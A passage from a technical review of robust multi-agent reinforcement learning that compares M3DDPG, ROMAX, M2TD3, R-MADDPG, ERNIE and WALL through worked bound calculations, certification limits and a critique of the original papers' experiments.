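| CROWN-IBP, slope 1 because 0.12 > 0.08 | 2a − (a + 0.1), at a = −0.08 | −0.18 |
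| Interval | lowest $2h_1$ minus highest $h_2$: 2(0) − 0.22 | −0.22 |
| ROMAX's mixture, β = 0.9 | 0.9(−0.22) + 0.1(−0.18) | −0.216 |

The triangle gives the true minimum here. The interval bound is more than twice as far below zero because it combines $h_1 = 0$, which requires $a \le 0$, with $h_2 = 0.22$, which requires $a = 0.12$. CROWN-IBP's slope rule happens to suit this critic poorly, as a slope of 0.5 would have given exactly −0.10. Reversing the proportions in ROMAX's mixture would give −0.184, still well below the true minimum.

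The triangle isn't always exact. If the 0.1 inside the critic becomes 0.05, the signs of both inputs become uncertain. The true minimum is −0.05, but the triangles allow $h_2$ to reach 0.068 at a = 0, so the bound is −0.068. Such gaps grow with the number of uncertain units and layers.

### Blending the bound into the updates

ROMAX doesn't train on the bound alone. A weight κ between 0 and 1 blends it with ordinary Q, because Sun and colleagues expect the bound to be loose early in training. The actor's gradient is

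$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i\approx\frac1S\sum_k\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i^k)\;\nabla_{a_i}\Big[(1-\kappa_i)\,Q_i(x^k,a_i,a_{-i}^k)+\kappa_i\,\underline{Q}_i(x^k,a_i)\Big]_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i^k)}$$

and the critic's target is

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\Big[(1-\kappa_i)\,Q_i'(x',a_i',a_{-i}')+\kappa_i\,\underline{Q}_i'(x',a_i')\Big]$$

κ determines how much the bound affects training, and setting it to 0 gives MADDPG. The published list of key settings doesn't include its value. The largest radius is 0.1. In the actor's gradient, the ordinary term uses the other agents' stored actions, while the bound covers the region around the actions their current actors would take. In the target, both terms start from the target actors' actions.

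If the bound were the exact minimum, the blended target would be the value of a game in which, at every step, the other agents deviate in the worst way with probability κ and otherwise behave as expected. With κ = 0.1, at least one deviation would occur in 93% of 25-step episodes.

ROMAX removes M3DDPG's dependence on the gradient's direction and size, but it still has a perturbation radius, along with κ and β. Sun and colleagues say ROMAX's main advantage over M3DDPG is that it has no step size to tune, although M3DDPG's fixed-length step size is also a perturbation radius.

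### A guaranteed floor is not a maximum

ROMAX maximizes a lower bound, which does not necessarily maximize the original inner objective, so Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they write that this objective is "guaranteed to be maximized". Let m(θ) be the true minimum of Q for an actor with weights θ, and let b(θ) be the bound, with b(θ) ≤ m(θ). If training raises b to 5, m is at least 5. This is an advantage over the one-step perturbation, where training can raise the value it measures while the true minimum falls. But a different actor might have a true minimum of 9 and a bound of only 3, and maximizing the bound would still favor the first actor.

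How much this matters depends on how loose the bound is. If b is never more than g below m, the actor that maximizes b has a true minimum within g of the best possible:

$$m(\theta_b)\;\ge\;b(\theta_b)\;\ge\;b(\theta_m)\;\ge\;m(\theta_m)-g$$

Here $\theta_b$ maximizes the bound and $\theta_m$ maximizes the true minimum. The paper's claim holds only when $g = 0$ or when the gap is the same for every actor.

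The two-unit critic shows how a loose bound makes an agent too cautious. Suppose agent i can choose between an open action, for which Q is the function above, and a safe action, for which Q is −0.15 whatever the opponent does. The open action is better both in expected play (−0.08) and in the true worst case (−0.10). But its interval bound is −0.22, so an agent trained on that bound chooses the safe action and does worse in both. The safe action looks better only because its value doesn't depend on the opponent, which makes its bound exact. A loose bound penalizes every action whose value depends on other agents in a complicated way, including actions that rely on a teammate's help.

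Blending reduces the caution. With the interval bound, the open action has a blended value of −0.08 − 0.14κ, which is higher than −0.15 as long as κ is below one half. But the blended value is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. At κ = 0.1 it is −0.094, which is above the true minimum of −0.10. For any κ below 1, training can also raise the blended objective by improving ordinary Q while the bound gets worse, so the bound has to be computed separately to tell whether it has risen.

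The critic's targets also pass the looseness on from step to step. If the bound is at most g too low in every situation, the critic's value can end up too low by as much as

$$\frac{\gamma\,\kappa\,g}{1-\gamma}$$

With ROMAX's discount factor of 0.99, this is 99κg, or about 21κg if the calculation stops at the end of a 25-step episode. As with M3DDPG's perturbed targets, only differences between situations affect the agent's choices, so it learns to avoid situations where the bound is loosest.

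This kind of caution lowers the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers. On a reduced version of ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues measured an error of 48.84% on unmodified images after normal training, 51.52% after training against gradient attacks and 84.04% after training with interval bounds. Too much caution can also lower the certified figure itself. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) trained single agents with increasing aversion to risk, and the certified returns first rose, then fell as the policies became overly conservative.

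### Can training tighten the bound?

In image classification, training a network on its interval bounds makes those bounds much tighter. Gowal and colleagues trained networks this way and then compared the bounds with the results of a near-exact solver. For handwritten digits and a radius of 0.3, interval propagation put the worst-case error at no more than 8.21%, and the solver lowered this only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The bounds were very loose at the start of training and tightened because the loss depends on them, which pushes the network towards weights for which interval arithmetic is accurate.

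A network adapts to the specific bound used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on digits with interval bounds at the same radius. Its certified error was 10.68% with interval propagation but 65.26% with CROWN, which is normally the tighter method.

ROMAX lacks the pressure that produces this effect. Classifier training adjusts the same weights that determine the bound, but gradient ascent on the bound in ROMAX changes only the actor. The critic's loss compares ordinary Q with the target and does not reward a critic for being easy to bound. The actor can get a better bound only by choosing actions for which the bound happens to be tighter, which in the two-unit example meant playing safe. Penalizing the gap between Q and its bound in the critic's loss would supply the pressure, but it could distort the critic's estimates.

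The usual precautions against loose bounds carry over more easily. Gowal and colleagues start with a radius of zero and the ordinary loss, then slowly increase the radius and phase in the robust loss. Zhang and colleagues report that training on interval bounds alone often diverges, whereas linear relaxations restrain the weights too much at large radii. They therefore start with CROWN-IBP and move gradually to interval bounds. The labels $\varepsilon_{\max}$ and $\beta_{\min}$ in ROMAX's settings suggest similar schedules.

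The other way to close the gap is to tighten the bounds, but for classifiers there is a limit to how tight they can get when each ReLU unit is relaxed separately. The triangle is the tightest convex shape around a single unit. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the triangle-relaxed problem exactly for many networks. The smallest perturbation that an attack found to fool a network was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest one the relaxation could prove harmless. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit with tighter constraints that treat a unit together with its inputs.

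Verification programs often tighten a bound by cutting the input region into pieces and bounding each piece separately. This is easier for a critic because so few of its inputs vary. In the two-unit example, cutting the opponent's range in half raises the interval bound from −0.22 to −0.18, and cutting it into quarters raises it to −0.13. The number of pieces doubles with each input that is split in half, so splitting ten action components already produces 1,024 pieces. For one or two other agents with two-dimensional actions, though, the method takes little computation.

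### How global is "globally worst"?

Sun and colleagues contrast M3DDPG's "locally worst" situations with the "approximate globally worst" ones that ROMAX explores. The relaxation covers only actions within the radius, but it covers all of them, including those that a gradient step would miss on the far side of a corner or a hill.

A radius of 0.1 is small in the particle environments. If an actor outputs five weights between 0 and 1, changing each by up to 0.1 shifts the net push along one axis by at most 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. A full reversal from left to right changes two of the weights by 1 each, ten times the radius. A partner that heads for another landmark is therefore outside the guarantee at nearly every step. If ROMAX agents cope better with opponents of "drastically different" behavior, a hope expressed in the paper, the certificate can't explain it, because the agents would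 have to generalize beyond the actions it covers.

The region around an actor's output also contains lists of weights that don't sum to 1, so the bound may allow for actions that no agent can take. Unlike the one-step perturbation, an interval bound doesn't correspond to any action. No opponent could produce the −0.22 in the example, so nobody can replay that worst case in the game to check whether it is as bad as the bound implies.

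### From the critic to the game

The certificate guarantees that the critic's output, Q, stays above a certain number for the current weights and a fixed action by agent i. It doesn't bound the reward. The critic may be wrong, its weights change at the next update, and the bounds cover only the records in a batch. The critic also isn't used after training.

It is possible to say what would turn such a bound into a guarantee on the return. Let x contain the full state, fix all the actors, and suppose that for every situation and every joint action

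$$Q_i(x,a)\;\le\;r_i(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\min_{\|a_{-i}'-\mu_{-i}(o_{-i}')\|\le\varepsilon}Q_i\big(x',\mu_i(o_i'),a_{-i}'\big)\Big]$$

In words, the critic's value never exceeds the next reward plus the discounted worst case after it. Repeatedly substituting the inequality into its own right-hand side shows that $Q_i$ never exceeds the true worst-case return. Convex relaxation could help check the inequality, since the check requires a lower bound on the minimum on the right-hand side. But the inequality must hold in every situation, and checking it requires the rules of the game. ROMAX only reduces the average squared error over sampled records. If the largest violation of the inequality is δ, the critic may overstate the guaranteed return by up to δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ in ROMAX.

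Research on single agents also distinguishes bounds on a learned Q from bounds on the return itself. CARRL, a 2020 method that Li, Panda and Xiang review, bounds Q-values when an agent's observations may be wrong, and the agent then picks the action with the highest guaranteed Q. CARRL uses its bound during play, which ROMAX does not, but the bound is still on a learned Q. Other methods certify the return. *CROP* (2021) computes lower bounds on cumulative reward under perturbed observations, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents with discrete actions to raise their certified expected return, and Li, Panda and Xiang extend such certificates to risk-averse agents.

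### Certified returns with several agents

One method does certify the return of a team. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to the agents' observations 10,000 times and let each agent take the action it chooses most often. If that action has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise and every alternative at most $p_B$, the choice can't change for any perturbation of the observation up to

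$$d=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, $p_A$ = 0.7 and $p_B$ = 0.3, the radius is about 0.05. Where an agent's choice isn't secure, the algorithm plays out both its favourite action and the runner-up, which produces a tree of possible episodes. The lowest total reward in the tree is the certified floor. For four agents in a small grid game called Switch, the floor was 14 for perturbations up to 0.036, while an actual attack reduced the reward to 14.4.

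The lower bound holds only with a certain probability, and the chance that it is wrong grows with the number of agents and steps. More importantly for M3DDPG and ROMAX, the certificate covers errors in the agents' observations, not changes in other agents' actions. Its tree is finite because each agent has only a few discrete actions, and continuous deviations by other agents would give it infinitely many branches.

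More recent multi-agent work mostly certifies behavior. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) uses bound propagation to check whether systems of agents with memory satisfy rules about the order of events, such as never reaching a forbidden state. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates how often an agent takes an undesired action. In a task where two agents must push a box together, the estimated rate was 1.18% on the smaller grid, with an error margin of 1.76 percentage points at 99% confidence. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) proves properties of a simplified probabilistic model of the agents, not of their networks.

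None of these methods guarantees an agent a minimum return when the other agents' actions deviate. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give some of the reasons in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Most tools check one decision at a time, and a policy that passes at every step can still fail through errors that build up over an episode. Methods that check whole episodes need a model of the environment and scale badly. The survey formulates the multi-agent problem only for full cooperation and lists strategic opponents as an open challenge.

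## What other training methods pursue the same aim?

M3DDPG and ROMAX assume that the other agents choose a new worst action at every step. Other methods also train policies to withstand changes in behavior or conditions, but they use a different inner problem. Some let the adversary control something other than actions, and one penalizes sensitivity instead of searching for low reward.

### A worst case that stays the same all episode

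A robot trained in simulation may later walk on a floor that is more slippery than the simulated one. But the floor won't change its friction at every step to make the robot fall. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, build this into their method, M2TD3. Let ω be the uncertain quantity, such as friction or the mass of the robot's torso, and let Ω be the range of values it may take. M2TD3 looks for the actor weights θ that maximize

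$$\min_{\omega\in\Omega}J_\omega(\theta)$$

where $J_\omega$ is the return when ω keeps one value for the whole episode.

The critic takes ω as an extra input, just as a centralized critic takes another agent's action. This makes the two methods easy to compare. If ω stands for the other agent's action, M3DDPG's recursion is

$$Q(s,a,\omega)=r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\omega'\in\Omega}Q(s',\mu(s'),\omega')\Big]$$

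and M2TD3's is

$$Q(s,a,\omega)=r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[Q(s',\mu(s'),\omega)\Big]$$

M2TD3 uses the same ω on both sides of the Bellman equation. It takes the minimum only afterwards, by searching for the ω with the lowest Q averaged over a batch of states.

Suppose a robot with a fast gait loses 1 point each time its left foot slips on a smooth floor or its right foot catches on a rough one. Over ten alternating steps, it loses 5 points on either floor. If the floor could change at every step, the worst case would be smooth under each left foot and rough under each right one, and the robot would lose 10. A careful gait that always loses 7 points is therefore better under M3DDPG's assumption that the worst case can change at every step, but worse under M2TD3's assumption that it stays fixed. The changing worst case is always at least as bad as the fixed one, because an adversary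 that can change ω can also keep it fixed.

A partner with settled habits is more like a fixed feature of the environment, such as the floor, than like M3DDPG's adversary, which can change its perturbation at every step. Using M2TD3 to prepare for unfamiliar partners, however, would require describing their possible habits with a few numerical parameters.

### Searching for the worst parameter

Like M3DDPG, M2TD3 takes one gradient step per update, but each step starts from the ω that the previous one reached, so the steps add up to a longer search. M2TD3 also maintains five candidates for the worst ω and moves only the one with the lowest Q. If a candidate comes too close to another or is almost never the worst, the algorithm replaces it with a random value. This gives the search a chance to escape a local minimum. On a task with a pole of unknown mass, the worst-case reward was 577 with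 one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten, with standard errors of about 90 to 130.

After an initial period of random values, M2TD3 also runs its training episodes with values of ω drawn from around the candidates, so its critic learns from real experience near the suspected worst case. M3DDPG's critic has no such experience of its perturbed actions.

The actor and ω move together in small steps because taking turns can fail. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), an older method, trains the agent while the adversary stays fixed, and then the reverse. Tanabe and colleagues give an example in which x maximizes and y minimizes

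$$y^2-x^2+\alpha xy$$

The solution is x = y = 0. The best reply to y is x = αy/2, and the best reply to x is y = −αx/2. With α = 3 and y starting at 1, alternating best replies give x = 1.5, y = −2.25 and x ≈ −3.4, moving further from the solution each time. However, small simultaneous gradient steps converge to zero in this example.

### M2TD3 against M3DDPG

Tanabe and colleagues compared the methods on 19 simulated robot tasks, each with one to three uncertain parameters. They adapted M3DDPG by treating ω as the action of a second agent. They measured each trained policy's average reward at 10 to 1,000 parameter settings and took the lowest. The table gives this worst-case reward for five tasks, averaged over ten training runs.

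| Task and uncertain parameter | M3DDPG | M2-DDPG | M2TD3 | Random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, torso mass | 490 | 1,280 | 3,840 | 3,510 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | −130 | 2,240 | 3,140 | 3,190 |
| Walker, friction | 890 | 1,190 | 2,830 | 2,190 |
| HumanoidStandup, torso mass | 80,000 | 80,900 | 93,300 | 96,800 |
| HalfCheetah, smaller range of friction | 1,260 | 4,510 | 5,270 | 6,760 |

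M2-DDPG is M2TD3 rebuilt on DDPG, so it is the fairest comparison with M3DDPG. M2-DDPG had the higher worst-case reward on 17 of the 19 tasks, and on the other two the difference was well within the error. M3DDPG's average reward over all parameter settings was usually lower too, for example 1,010 against 3,500 on HalfCheetah with the larger range of friction. Tanabe and colleagues conclude that M3DDPG trains against a stronger adversary than these tasks contain. That explanation fits the results, but M2-DDPG also searches with several candidates, which could account for some of the difference.

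In a second test, an adversary pushed the robots with a force that could change at every step. Tanabe and colleagues measured the worst case with a disruptive adversary, an opponent trained from scratch to minimize the reward of a fixed, already trained agent. M2-DDPG and M3DDPG did about equally well on four of five robots, with 1,750 and 1,630 on the walker, for example. M2-DDPG was far ahead only on the one-legged hopper, with 2,160 against 690. Two changes could each explain why the gap mostly closed. The disturbance in this test matches M3DDPG's assumption, and M2-DDPG trained just one adversary instead of several candidates.

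The table's other columns matter at least as much for judging M3DDPG. M2TD3 uses TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates for the target. On the Ant task, moving from DDPG to TD3 raised the worst-case reward by 2,560, more than three times the difference between M3DDPG and M2-DDPG. Tanabe and colleagues kept DDPG as the base algorithm for M3DDPG because they found it difficult to fit TD3 into M3DDPG's framework.

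The last column shows TD3 trained with a random ω in each episode and no search for the worst case. Its worst-case reward was higher than M2TD3's on 6 of the 19 tasks, including both tasks with a deliberately small range. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when performance varies little over the range, good average performance also gives good worst-case performance, while max-min training is harder to optimize. M3DDPG also uses small ranges, and this is one more reason to compare it with random perturbations.

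A compromise called SoftM2TD3 weights each candidate by how often it has been the worst. Its worst-case reward was higher than M2TD3's on 9 of the 19 tasks, so relaxing the focus on the worst case did little harm.

### When does a changed action amount to a changed environment?

Tanabe and colleagues could apply M3DDPG to friction and mass because, for the agent in training, other agents are part of the environment. Fix the others' policies and let δ be a change to their actions. Agent i then faces a single-agent problem with the reward and transition function

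$$\tilde r_\delta(s,a_i)=r_i\big(s,a_i,\mu_{-i}(o_{-i})+\delta\big)$$

$$\tilde P_\delta(s'\mid s,a_i)=P\big(s'\mid s,a_i,\mu_{-i}(o_{-i})+\delta\big)$$

Every perturbed action therefore amounts to a perturbed environment. A perturbed environment amounts to a perturbed action only if some permitted action produces the same reward and next-state probabilities. In predator-prey, a gust of wind that adds 0.1 to a predator's push has the same effect as the predator pushing 0.1 harder. But if the ground becomes slippery under the prey, no predator can reproduce the effect from a distance. Training against perturbed actions gives no guarantee of robustness to such changes.

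Three details decide whether the two kinds of robustness really match:

- M3DDPG's worst action may depend on the situation and on agent i's own action, so the matching environment must be free to change in the same way. A floor with constant friction is not.
- One action changes the reward and the next state together. If a method lets an adversary choose them separately, it may prepare for combinations that no action could cause.
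- The size of a change depends on how one measures it. In a game without randomness, even a tiny extra push moves all the probability from one next state to another. By a measure that counts how much probability has moved, this is the largest change possible. By a transport distance, it is a small one.

The same translation works when the agent's own action changes. Nie and colleagues train a single agent against shifts in its own action and report better robustness to several kinds of action perturbation on continuous-control tasks. This model suits a faulty motor and could represent slippery ground under the prey, but it leaves out changes in the predators' actions.

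### An adversary that controls rewards

In 2020 Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, put the adversary in the rewards and transitions directly. They add a player called "nature", which picks the worst model for each agent in every state. Agent i's value in their robust Markov game satisfies

$$V_i(s)=\max_{\pi_i}\;\min_{R_i,\,P}\;\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\pi_i,\;a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}^*}\Big[R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')\Big]$$

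where the minimum is over the rewards and transition probabilities considered possible in state s. The other agents play their equilibrium policies $\pi_{-i}^*$, so only nature is hostile. A predator can therefore still count on its partners, which it can't do under M3DDPG's objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the sets of possible models are compact (closed and bounded).

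The R-MADDPG algorithm covers only uncertain rewards. For each agent, a neural network represents nature, and its output replaces the observed reward in the critic's target. Training moves this network towards lower rewards and the agent's actor towards higher Q. Nature's network doesn't need to account for later steps, because its choice of reward has no effect on the next state.

When rewards are uncertain, the exact worst case can be trivial. If every reward could be up to 1 point lower than it seems, the worst case lowers them all by 1, and the best policies stay the same. Robustness to reward uncertainty changes behavior only if some rewards are more uncertain than others.

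In the experiments, the agents learned in particle environments from rewards with added random noise of level λ. A trained actor doesn't use rewards, so the noise could affect the agents only during training. The results therefore show how well each algorithm learns from unreliable rewards, not how robust it is to new partners. Zhang and colleagues note that M3DDPG was not designed for noisy rewards, and they included it in two tasks because reviewers had asked for the comparison.

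In keep-away, they counted how many steps per episode the agent occupied the target. The opponent in the table had trained with R-MADDPG.

| Agent's training | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| M3DDPG | 16.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| R-MADDPG | 5.2 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

R-MADDPG did best at the highest noise level but lost more than two thirds of the agent's performance without noise. M3DDPG's lead over MADDPG at λ = 1 is within the 95% confidence intervals (about ±3 for both). In cooperative navigation, all three methods succeeded in nearly every episode without noise, and only R-MADDPG kept a high success rate as the noise grew.

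R-MADDPG may succeed because its nature network predicts rewards, rather than because it lowers them. Predicting rewards can average out noise, which alone would steady the critic's targets. If the noise has the same bounds everywhere, training against the exact worst case would leave the policies unchanged. Zhang and colleagues similarly conjecture that in predator-prey without noise, the nature network simply fits the reward function. Comparing R-MADDPG with a version whose network is trained only to predict rewards, not to lower them, would settle the question.

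### Penalizing sensitivity

ERNIE, the method proposed in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, searches for the perturbation that *changes* a policy's output most, whether or not it lowers the reward. For agent k with observation $o_k$, the penalty is

$$R(o_k;\theta_k)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}D\big(\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k+\delta),\,\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k)\big)$$

Here ρ is the largest observation error considered, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss. An actor that ignored its observation would have no penalty, so the weight has to be small enough for the agent to keep reacting to its observations.

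A theorem in the paper connects smoothness to reward. Suppose the policy is a probability distribution over finitely many actions, an observation error of size ρ changes it by at most Lρ, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The policy's value then changes by at most

$$\frac{2L\rho}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.95, the bound is 800Lρ. Two values can differ by at most 40, so the bound is informative only when Lρ is below 0.05, meaning the error moves less than 2.5% of the probability from one action to another. The theorem covers errors in observations, so it doesn't apply when a partner acts differently and the agent observes this correctly.

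ERNIE finds δ with several steps of gradient ascent. This made training unstable, and the remedy was a *Stackelberg gradient*, named after games in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's reply. The policy is the leader and the perturbation is the follower. Since δ is the result of gradient steps that depend on θ, the full derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}$$

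Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the first part, and M3DDPG leaves out the corresponding term in its actor update.

For example, let the policy be π(o) = θo and let D be the squared difference, so that R = θ²δ². If δ starts at 0.1, one ascent step of size 0.5 changes it to 0.1(1 + θ²), which is 0.2 when θ = 1. The first and second parts of the derivative are then both 0.08. Lowering θ reduces the penalty in two ways, because it weakens the policy's response to the perturbation and also makes the perturbation smaller. If the search always found the exact worst case at a fixed distance ρ, the second part would be zero here.

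In traffic-light control, agents trained with ERNIE on a grid of four intersections sometimes transferred much better to larger grids. On a grid of 36 intersections, ERNIE raised the reward from −321 to −153 with QCOMBO as the base algorithm, but with COMA the reward fell slightly, from −331 to −337. Under strong observation noise, COMA agents trained with ERNIE scored higher than those trained without it (−102 against −113), but they also scored higher without noise (−78 against −94). The noise lowered their reward by 24 points, compared with 19 for the agents trained without ERNIE. Part of ERNIE's advantage under changed conditions therefore comes from a policy that is better even without those changes.

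The paper compares ERNIE with M3DDPG in particle environments, but only under observation noise. ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG in every case. M3DDPG also gave some protection against the noise, which surprised the researchers because M3DDPG perturbs actions and not observations. Running 50 episodes of cooperative navigation took 1.1 seconds with MADDPG, 1.8 with ERNIE and 3.3 with the paper's version of M3DDPG.

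### When an agent replaces its whole action

A variant called ERNIE-A deals with malicious actions. For discrete actions, its penalty applies to a critic for the whole team:

$$R^A(s,a)=\max_{a'}\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big)^2$$

where a′ may differ from a in the actions of at most K agents. Each of these agents can switch to any action, however different. This covers a partner's occasional complete departures, which M3DDPG's small radius leaves out.

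The search tries every alternative action of every agent, keeps the one that changes Q most, and repeats this until K agents have changed actions. With K = 1, which the researchers found sufficient, the search is exact. Three agents with five actions each then need at most 15 evaluations of Q. For larger K, the search can miss harm that arises only when two particular agents change actions together.

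However, the penalty makes the critic's estimate less sensitive to any one agent's action without making the game itself less sensitive. If a teammate's mistake lowers the reward by 10 points, a critic that satisfies the penalty perfectly will fail to predict that drop. M3DDPG lowers the value of situations in which others could do harm, so its agents learn to avoid them. ERNIE-A's penalty could lead the critic to underestimate the same danger, although the critic's ordinary loss counteracts this. In the traffic task, an attacker changed a randomly chosen agent's action 3% or 5% of the time, and ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than both the base algorithm and a version trained with random noise. There was no comparison with M3DDPG.

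Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested ERNIE against a more organized attacker. The Wolfpack attack first forces one random agent to take the action with the lowest team Q. It then estimates which teammates would change their behavior most in response, and forces them to take harmful actions over the next three steps. The attack uses a predictive model to pick the moments when the whole sequence should lower Q most.

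The tests used six StarCraft scenarios from SMAC. All methods built on QMIX, which combines the agents' individual Q-values into a team value. The table gives average win rates in percent.

| Training | No attack | Random attack | Evolved attackers, one target at a time | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX alone | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
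| RAP (several adversaries) | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ROMANCE (evolved adversaries) | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Under the Wolfpack attack, ERNIE's win rate was about 11 percentage points higher than that of QMIX alone, but 13 points lower than that of agents trained with random attacks. In a scenario with eight marines on each side, ERNIE won only 26% of its games. Lee and colleagues mention that ERNIE regularizes both observations and actions but give the formula only for observations, so the result may be weak evidence of how well ERNIE-A performs.

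WALL, their own method, trains agents under the Wolfpack attack. This gives it an advantage in the last column, even though the test attackers came from separate training runs. But WALL also did best against the other two kinds of attack. Unlike M3DDPG's agents, its agents experience the forced actions in the game itself and can learn to respond, for instance by moving in to protect a teammate under attack.

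### The methods side by side

| Method | What changes | Who chooses the change | How training finds it | What theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3DDPG | Other agents' actions, slightly, at every step | A hostile version of all other agents | One gradient step on Q | Nothing about the true minimum |
| ROMAX | Other agents' actions within a radius, at every step | A hostile version of all other agents | Convex relaxation of the critic | A lower bound on the critic's Q, not on the return |
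| M2TD3 | A parameter of the environment, fixed for each episode | An adversary that chooses once | Gradient descent on several candidates | Nothing for neural networks |
| Nie and colleagues' method | The agent's own action | An adversary that knows the agent's policy | Policy training that accounts for the best attack | Worst-case return never falls when the policy improves, for one agent and exact values |
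| R-MADDPG | Rewards | Nature, separately against each agent | A trained network for nature | An equilibrium exists in finite games |
| ERNIE | Observations, slightly | An adversary that maximizes the change in output | Several gradient steps, with the Stackelberg gradient | A limit on lost value if the policy is known to be smooth |
| ERNIE-A | The whole action of up to K agents | An adversary that maximizes the change in Q | Trying each alternative action | An exact search for K = 1, but no bound on the return |
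| WALL | The whole actions of several agents in turn | An attacker that plays during training | Low team Q and a predictive model | Convergence for a fixed attacker |

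## What did the original experiments measure?

No one has proved that training with M3DDPG or ROMAX raises an agent's worst-case return, so the case for both methods depends on experiments. The original papers pit agents trained by different algorithms against each other (cross-play) and train disruptive adversaries against each finished agent.

### M3DDPG against MADDPG

Li and colleagues trained both algorithms on covert communication, keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey. They tested all the policies on the same 2,500 starting configurations of landmarks and agents, so that no algorithm got easier starts than another. This doesn't account for variation between training runs, because adding test episodes gives more information only about the policies already trained.

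Each task has a team and an opponent, and each side was trained with either M3DDPG or MADDPG, which gives four pairings. Li and colleagues scored each pairing by the team's reward, scaled to between 0 and 1. In all four tasks, the score was highest when an M3DDPG team met a MADDPG opponent and lowest when a MADDPG team met an M3DDPG opponent. M3DDPG therefore did better than MADDPG in both roles, whichever algorithm the other side used.

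The size of those wins is unknown, because Li and colleagues report the results only as a bar chart of scaled scores. Lowe and colleagues used the same kind of chart for MADDPG, but they also gave the raw numbers in an appendix. When they tested agents with several sub-policies in keep-away, the opponent held the target for between 7.74 and 8.35 steps on average, depending on which side had the sub-policies. If the scaling maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, that 8% difference fills the whole chart.

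Li and colleagues also report neither error bars nor the number of training runs. Lowe and colleagues had used ten random seeds for covert communication and physical deception, and three for keep-away and predator-prey.

Even a large win wouldn't show that M3DDPG's agents are more robust, because an agent that has learned the game better will score higher against all opponents, including unfamiliar ones. Robustness concerns how much an agent's score drops when the opponent becomes unfamiliar, and a chart of winners doesn't separate this from general skill.

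### Opponents trained to disrupt

For the harsher test, Li and colleagues held each trained team's policies fixed and trained a new opponent whose reward was the negative of the team's. Because only the opponent was learning, they could train it with the single-agent algorithm DDPG. They plotted the team's reward until the opponent's training converged. M3DDPG's teams ended up with more reward than MADDPG's in all four tasks, though the paper again reports the results only as curves, without numbers.

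This test measures very different things in different tasks. In covert communication, Eve has no influence on Bob, so she can lower the team's reward only by reconstructing the message better, which is already her goal. The disruptive Eve is therefore just a new eavesdropper with plenty of time to study a code that no longer changes. In physical deception, as Li and colleagues point out, a smart enough opponent may infer the target from the team's first moves.

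In predator-prey, the three predators are the fixed team and the prey is the disruptive adversary. A prey whose reward is the negative of the predators' reward has no penalty for leaving the area, unless Li and colleagues added it back. Without the penalty, the prey could run away for good, and the predators would earn little however well they hunt.

Neither the M3DDPG paper nor the ROMAX paper includes the most direct test, which would fix all the trained policies, shift the other agents' actions during play by up to ε in the most harmful direction a search can find, and measure the return. The agents trained for this condition. If M3DDPG's agents did no better than MADDPG's in this test, their wins in cross-play would need another explanation, such as more varied training data.

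### The ROMAX tournament in predator-prey

Sun and colleagues give much more detail. They trained MADDPG, M3DDPG and ROMAX with five seeds each. For every pairing of algorithms, they played all 25 combinations of seeds for ten episodes each, a total of 250 episodes per pairing. The table shows the average reward per step, first for the predators and then for the prey.

| Predators trained with | MADDPG prey | M3DDPG prey | ROMAX prey | Predators' total |
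|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −0.017 / −0.550 | 0.160 / −0.502 | 0.031 / −0.406 | 0.174 |
| M3DDPG | 0.307 / −0.718 | 0.250 / −0.609 | −0.043 / −0.290 | 0.514 |
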